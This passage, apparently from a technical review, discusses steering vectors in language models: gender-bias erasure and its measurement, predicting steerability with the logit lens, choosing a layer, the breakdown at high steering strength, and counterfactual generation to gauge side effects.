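They pick the layer with the lowest error, excluding the last 5% of layers. This avoids running a steered model at every layer. The correlation between projections and disparity scores generally rose with depth, and the chosen layers were late, such as layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

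### Removing the gender component

Adding the same vector to every prompt would overcorrect some and undercorrect others. Cyberey and colleagues therefore make the change proportional to the gender component that is already there. For a vector v of length one,

new h = h + λ (v · h) v

Setting λ to −1 gives ordinary erasure along one direction, applied at a single layer to every word of the prompt. Setting it to −2 moves the hidden vector to its mirror image on the other side of zero along that direction.

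The table shows the bias score (the square root of the average squared disparity) before and after erasure, for both the weighted vector and the plain difference between averages. The second column gives the correlation between disparity scores and projections onto the weighted vector.

| Model | Correlation | Bias before | After, plain vector | After, weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
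| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The bias score fell in all eight models, and the weighted vector did better than the plain one in six of them. Changing the threshold from 0.05 to any value between 0.01 and 0.3 changed the remaining bias by less than 0.05.

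Cyberey and colleagues consider the correlation a good indicator of how well erasure will work, but their figures only weakly support this across models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-NeMo-12B have the same correlation, 0.98, and started with the same bias, yet after erasure half of the bias remained in Llama and 3% in Mistral. A direction can therefore track a model's answers almost perfectly and still control only part of them.

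The score also counts correct answers as bias. About half of the sentences kept their gendered words, so a model that answers *female* after reading about a woman gets a disparity near 1. If one sentence in a hundred had a disparity of 1, the overall score would be at least 0.1. Mistral-NeMo-12B scored 0.02, so it must have practically stopped favouring either gender in its answers, even for sentences that stated one. The equalising penalty had the same weakness when it pushed *he* and *she* towards equal probability after "The king laughed because".

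### Other tasks, and a misplaced zero

The researchers then applied the vector for Qwen-1.8B, the smallest model, to a different task, in which the model had to fill the gap in sentences such as "The surgeon assured the patient that __ would do the best possible job" with a male, female or neutral pronoun. The projections still correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for female over male pronouns. But most of them were positive, even where the model preferred *he*, so erasure corrected these cases too little. Raising the strength to λ = −1.5 did not help.

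The problem was the position of zero, as it may have been in the French adjective experiment. The formula treats a projection of zero as neutral, but the hidden vectors for the new task were centred elsewhere. When the researchers subtracted the average vector of a third of the examples, erasure brought many more preferences close to zero. At λ = −2 the preferences flipped, as the formula predicts. The direction therefore transferred to the new task, although its neutral point had to be recalculated.

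In a third test, the model predicted the job of a person with a given first name in a given industry. Before steering, the largest gaps between female and male names were for *software engineer* and *product manager* in technology, and for *nurse* and *doctor* in healthcare. After steering, most gaps narrowed, and *healthcare professional* became relatively more common for male names.

None of these tests measures damage to other abilities, such as recalling facts or writing grammatical text. The bias score could not reveal this damage, because a model that answered every question about gender with nonsense would score zero.

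### Reading a concept with the output vectors

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposes a way to predict which concepts a vector can steer and at which layer. It uses the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final normalisation and output vectors to a hidden vector from an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. A layer's *linear accessibility* is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer as the most likely word in the whole vocabulary. This doesn't require training a probe, because the output vectors already exist.

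Billa tested 25 two-valued concepts on Gemma-2-2B, most with about 88 prompts for each value. To steer the model toward one value, Billa took the difference between the two values' average hidden vectors, added it on prompts with the other value, and measured how much the probability of the target word rose. The table shows the highest accessibility and the largest gain at any layer for eight of the concepts.

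| Concept | Linear accessibility | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| he / she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant / animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| singular / plural | 0.142 | 0.050 |
| positive / negative | 0.131 | 0.019 |
| ancient / modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Over the 24 concepts with a measured gain, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.86. Much of this comes from concepts with almost no accessibility, which hardly respond to steering. Among the 12 concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation is only 0.52. On a small model, accessibility therefore identifies concepts that will hardly respond to steering, but it is poor at ranking the rest. In larger models, the correlation above the same threshold is higher, at 0.86 for 13 concepts in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.84 for 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

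Billa also gives a gain of only 0.012 for gender and discusses the concept as one of the measure's failures. The figure consistent with the other concepts' results is 0.151, because using it reproduces the rank correlation of 0.52 across the 12 concepts, while using 0.012 would give about 0.15. Billa explains the small gain by saying that *she* already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. That explanation is weak, because a change in logits moves a probability most when it is near one half.

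Accessibility should predict steering success because part of the steering vector reaches the output layer unchanged. That part raises a word's logit roughly in proportion to v · u(w), so it helps only if the target word's output vector is aligned with v. For solid/liquid, the target word ranked first among the words the direction favoured. For even/odd, *odd* ranked below 13,000th, which explains why steering failed despite moderate accessibility. Accessibility shows only that the right word comes out ahead, while the gain also depends on how much the vector raises that word's logit and on the word's initial probability. Two concepts such as he/she and plant/animal can therefore have almost equal accessibility but very different gains.

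### Which layer to steer

Billa also measured five broader groups of prompts, such as arithmetic and geography, at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Accessibility was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect, so its accuracy was useless for choosing a layer to steer.

Adding a vector at the middle layer, a common choice, also failed. At layer 13, a vector from London to Paris did not change Gemma's continuation of "Big Ben is located in", but at layer 22 it made Gemma continue with "the heart of Paris, France". Yet Brinkmann and colleagues switched gender in translations by intervening in the middle layers of larger models. These results would be consistent if the middle layers already encode the concept in a form that the output vectors do not capture. In support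 of this, a small network that Billa trained to correct the hidden vectors recovered most answers at layer 15. Billa expects features from sparse autoencoders, which Brinkmann and colleagues used, to be most useful in such layers, but has not tested this.

A middle layer can point to the opposite gender from the answer. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models that read images and text, using generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When asked to guess the person's gender, all four called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of US hairdressers are women.

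The researchers converted the hidden vector for each image patch into the space of the model's word vectors. They then found the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms and averaged their genders to get a score. Male associations grew stronger towards the output, whereas female ones peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then weakened. For some occupations, such as babysitter, the patch scores leaned female although the model answered *male*. Changing clothes from blue to pink greatly reduced the male association, so the score reflects cultural cues as well as occupations.

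The researchers interpret the pattern as late layers suppressing the female association. But a score based on neighbouring words, like a probe, cannot show that later layers use what it detects. The model could also answer *male* because it tends to produce that word after such a question, regardless of the picture. Under either explanation, a direction that matches the images in the middle of the network may not match the model's answer. This fits Cyberey and colleagues' finding that projections track the output better in later layers.

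### Why very strong steering erases the prompt

When an experimenter adds a vector after the final normalisation, the original logits remain part of the sum at any strength. If the experimenter adds it inside the network instead, the prompt's influence on the output fades away as the strength increases. Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a short proof of this for transformers in general.

Let h be the hidden vector that would have reached the end without steering, a the strength and R(a) everything that the later layers compute differently because of the steering. The final hidden vector is h + a v + R(a). Each later layer normalises its input before using it, so its result stays within fixed limits however large a becomes. R(a) is therefore bounded. Normalisation also ignores the overall length of a vector, so dividing by a changes nothing:

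norm(h + a v + R(a)) = norm(h/a + v + R(a)/a)

As a grows, the first and last terms on the right shrink to zero and only norm(v) remains. Every prompt then leads to the same context vector and the same next-word probabilities.

Suppose two prompts have the hidden vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4). Scaled to length one, these are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), which differ clearly. If we add 100 times the vector (1, 0) to each before scaling, they become (0.999, 0.039) and (0.999, 0.041), which are almost the same. A gender vector added at this strength would make the model predict the same next word after "He is my" as in a recipe.

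In experiments at a steering strength of 200, a vector for joy made words such as *happiness*, *ecstatic* and *laughter* likely. The word probabilities no longer depend on the prompt, so the model's prediction loss on ordinary text stops rising.

At low strengths, the loss grows with the square of the strength, because training has already brought the loss close to a minimum, where a small step in any direction changes it almost not at all. Doubling a low strength therefore makes the increase in loss about four times as large. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found this U-shaped curve on a million tokens of web text in all the models they tested. They suggest first finding the strength at which the output breaks down, then choosing the most effective strength below it that keeps the loss within a set limit.

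Cyberey and colleagues' method avoids the extreme case because, at λ = −1, it never changes a hidden vector by more than the vector's existing component along v. Whether it makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text is still an open question, since a component that predicts gender may also help to predict other words.

### Behaviours that respond and behaviours that don't

Even at a sensible strength, steering works for some behaviours and fails for others. Braun compared 36 behaviours and personality traits in Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). For each one, Braun ran 250 questions through the model twice, once with the answer that matched the behaviour appended and once with the answer that didn't, and took the difference between the two hidden vectors at layer 13. The steering vector is the average of the 250 differences.

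Steering worked better when the individual differences pointed the same way as their average. It also worked better when the two kinds of answer were further apart along the steering vector. Braun measured this separation as

d′ = |mean of matching − mean of non-matching| / √(½ (variance of matching + variance of non-matching))

where the means and variances refer to the projections of the hidden vectors.

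Disagreement may contribute to the first result by making the steering vector shorter, but length alone cannot explain the failures. If every difference has length one, the length of their average equals their average cosine with it. At an average cosine of 0.2, the steering vector would be a fifth as long as it would be with perfect agreement, so adding it would do less. But Braun also found that when agreement was poor, steering pushed the answer the *wrong* way on more questions. A shorter vector would weaken the effect without reversing it.

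A lack of data is also an unlikely cause. For most behaviours, the average over 150 examples already had a cosine above 0.95 with the average over 500. The wording of the prompts didn't matter much either. Seven kinds of prompt, with and without instructions or examples, gave clearly different vectors that worked about equally well, and behaviours that responded poorly with one kind tended to respond poorly with the others. Braun concludes that a straight line is too simple to capture some behaviours. The evidence rules out several alternative explanations, but Braun didn't directly test for a curved representation.

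Braun's result seems to conflict with Billa's finding that good separation is a weak predictor of steering success, but the two made different comparisons. Braun compared behaviours at a fixed layer and measured separation along the steering vector itself. Billa compared layers and let the probe use any direction among 2,304 dimensions, so it could almost always find one that separated the two groups.

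### More concepts than dimensions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, ask why the same steering vector works on some prompts and fails on others. They start from the fact that a space with d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more concepts than dimensions cannot keep them all perpendicular. Steering one concept must then affect some others, even ones unrelated in meaning.

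The overlap also makes a vector ambiguous. Suppose a two-dimensional model encodes "female" as (1, 0), "formal" as (0, 1) and "royal" as (1, 1). A difference of (1, 1) between two texts could mean that the second is female and formal, or that it is royal.

The cylinder in the hypothesis represents the space around one prompt. Its axis runs from the prompt's hidden vector to the vector the same prompt would have if the output expressed the target concept. A steering vector built from many prompts rarely points exactly along this axis. According to Gao and colleagues, its sideways part can help the concept appear or hold it back, depending on where that part points in a plane perpendicular to the axis. They prove that the axis and the steering vector alone are not enough to predict reliably which will happen.

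The hypothesis was tested with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. As it predicts, shrinking the sideways part of the vector delayed the concept's appearance but kept the text coherent up to higher steering strengths. Prompts whose axes pointed in similar directions should need similar strengths if the axis determines the outcome, but they showed no such tendency (the correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero).

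The geometric limit is real, but it doesn't show that the interference is large, because most pairs of directions in such large spaces are almost perpendicular. The missing correlation is also weak evidence for a cylinder. Any source of variation between prompts that the axis doesn't capture would produce the same result, including noise in the automatic judgements of when a concept appears.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

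Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, trace the same variation to quantities that an experimenter can compute for each context. Suppose a small step along a steering vector changes the logit of each word w by δ(w). To a first approximation, the total probability q of the concept's words then changes by the product of three numbers:

- *capacity*, the standard deviation of δ(w), with each word weighted by its current probability
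- *responsiveness*, which equals √(q (1 − q))
- *alignment*, the correlation between δ(w) and a label that is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, with the same weights

In the toy vocabulary after "He is my", a unit step towards female lowers the logit of *father* by 1, raises that of *mother* by 1 and does not change that of *friend*. If *mother* is the only concept word, capacity is 0.651, responsiveness is 0.286 and alignment is 0.760. Their product, 0.142, is the initial rate at which the probability of *mother* rises. If that probability had started at 0.0001, responsiveness would have been 0.01, and even a perfectly aligned vector would at first have barely raised it.

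The researchers measured these three factors for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept's words less likely.

Depending on the model, the output was sensitive mainly to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and these directions varied with the context. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to the 2.5% of tokens that had already been most likely.

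The best direction for a concept also changed with the context. The best directions for the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2 in most of the models, and a direction taken from another context had at most 40% of the local direction's alignment. The effect of steering also depended on the word where it was applied. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", steering towards *green* had a 3.2 times larger effect at the earlier word *green* than at the final word. The final word had more than three times the capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at *green*.

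These measurements help decide between the competing accounts of unreliable steering. Gao and colleagues show that the direction of the axis doesn't predict how the model will respond to steering on a given prompt. Shafran and Geva show that the response is far from random once you account for the current probabilities and the remaining layers. Crowded concepts could still be one reason alignment varies, but neither study isolates their contribution. Doing so would require measuring alignment while changing only the number of concepts or dimensions, for instance in small models trained for the purpose.

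Capacity also measures the weakness seen in the informal GPT-2 experiment, where later layers barely reacted to a probe's direction. Differences between averages had, on average, 26% more capacity than probe directions. Shafran and Geva therefore trained *causal probes*, which may use only high-capacity directions. Detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but the steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama-3.1-8B and by 118% in Gemma-2-9B. However, causal probes often performed only about as well as the difference between averages, so they may bring little benefit to an experimenter who already uses that difference.

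### What an unrelated sentence would have been

Probabilities show how steering changes a model on average, but not what it does to a particular text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, developed a way to compare a sentence with the one the steered model would have written under the same random draw.

A program can draw a word from a softmax by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the word with the highest sum. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the program chooses each word with exactly its softmax probability. Because the random numbers are separate from the model, the program can change the model and reuse them. For an existing sentence, the program draws random numbers that would have produced it.

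In the toy vocabulary, steering "He is my" fully to female changes the logits of *father*, *mother* and *friend* from 2, 0 and 1 to 0, 2 and 1. Suppose the random numbers for the three words are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3.

| Word | Sum before steering | Sum after steering |
|---|---|---|
| father | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| mother | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| friend | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The original text has *friend* and the steered text has *mother*, although the probability of *friend* is 0.245 in both cases. In other draws, *friend* replaces *father*, so *friend* appears equally often on average. Even dual steering, which aims to keep the probability of *friend* constant, could change individual texts in this way.

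GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences. The researchers steered the models from male to female using a matrix and a vector computed from biographies, and counted the edits between each original continuation and its steered version. Steering caused every difference, because the two continuations would otherwise be identical. Simai and colleagues later tested the same steering method.

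The most precise intervention, with an edit distance of 10% to 15%, was a method for editing single facts, such as changing the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Gender steering was less precise and altered continuations that had nothing to do with gender. This is partly because each changed word affects the words after it, so a small initial change can lead to a different sentence.

Edit distance overstates the damage in that it also counts intended changes and harmless synonyms. Many Wikipedia sentences are about people, and gender steering is supposed to change *he* to *she* in those. Reading the results helps to separate intended changes from damage. In one sentence about the Louvre, for example, the edited model moved the museum to Rome as intended but also replaced its French founder with Pope Hadrian and its founding date of 1308 with 1108. A reader of the gender results would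 need to distinguish changed pronouns, changed professions, and changes in sentences that mention no one.
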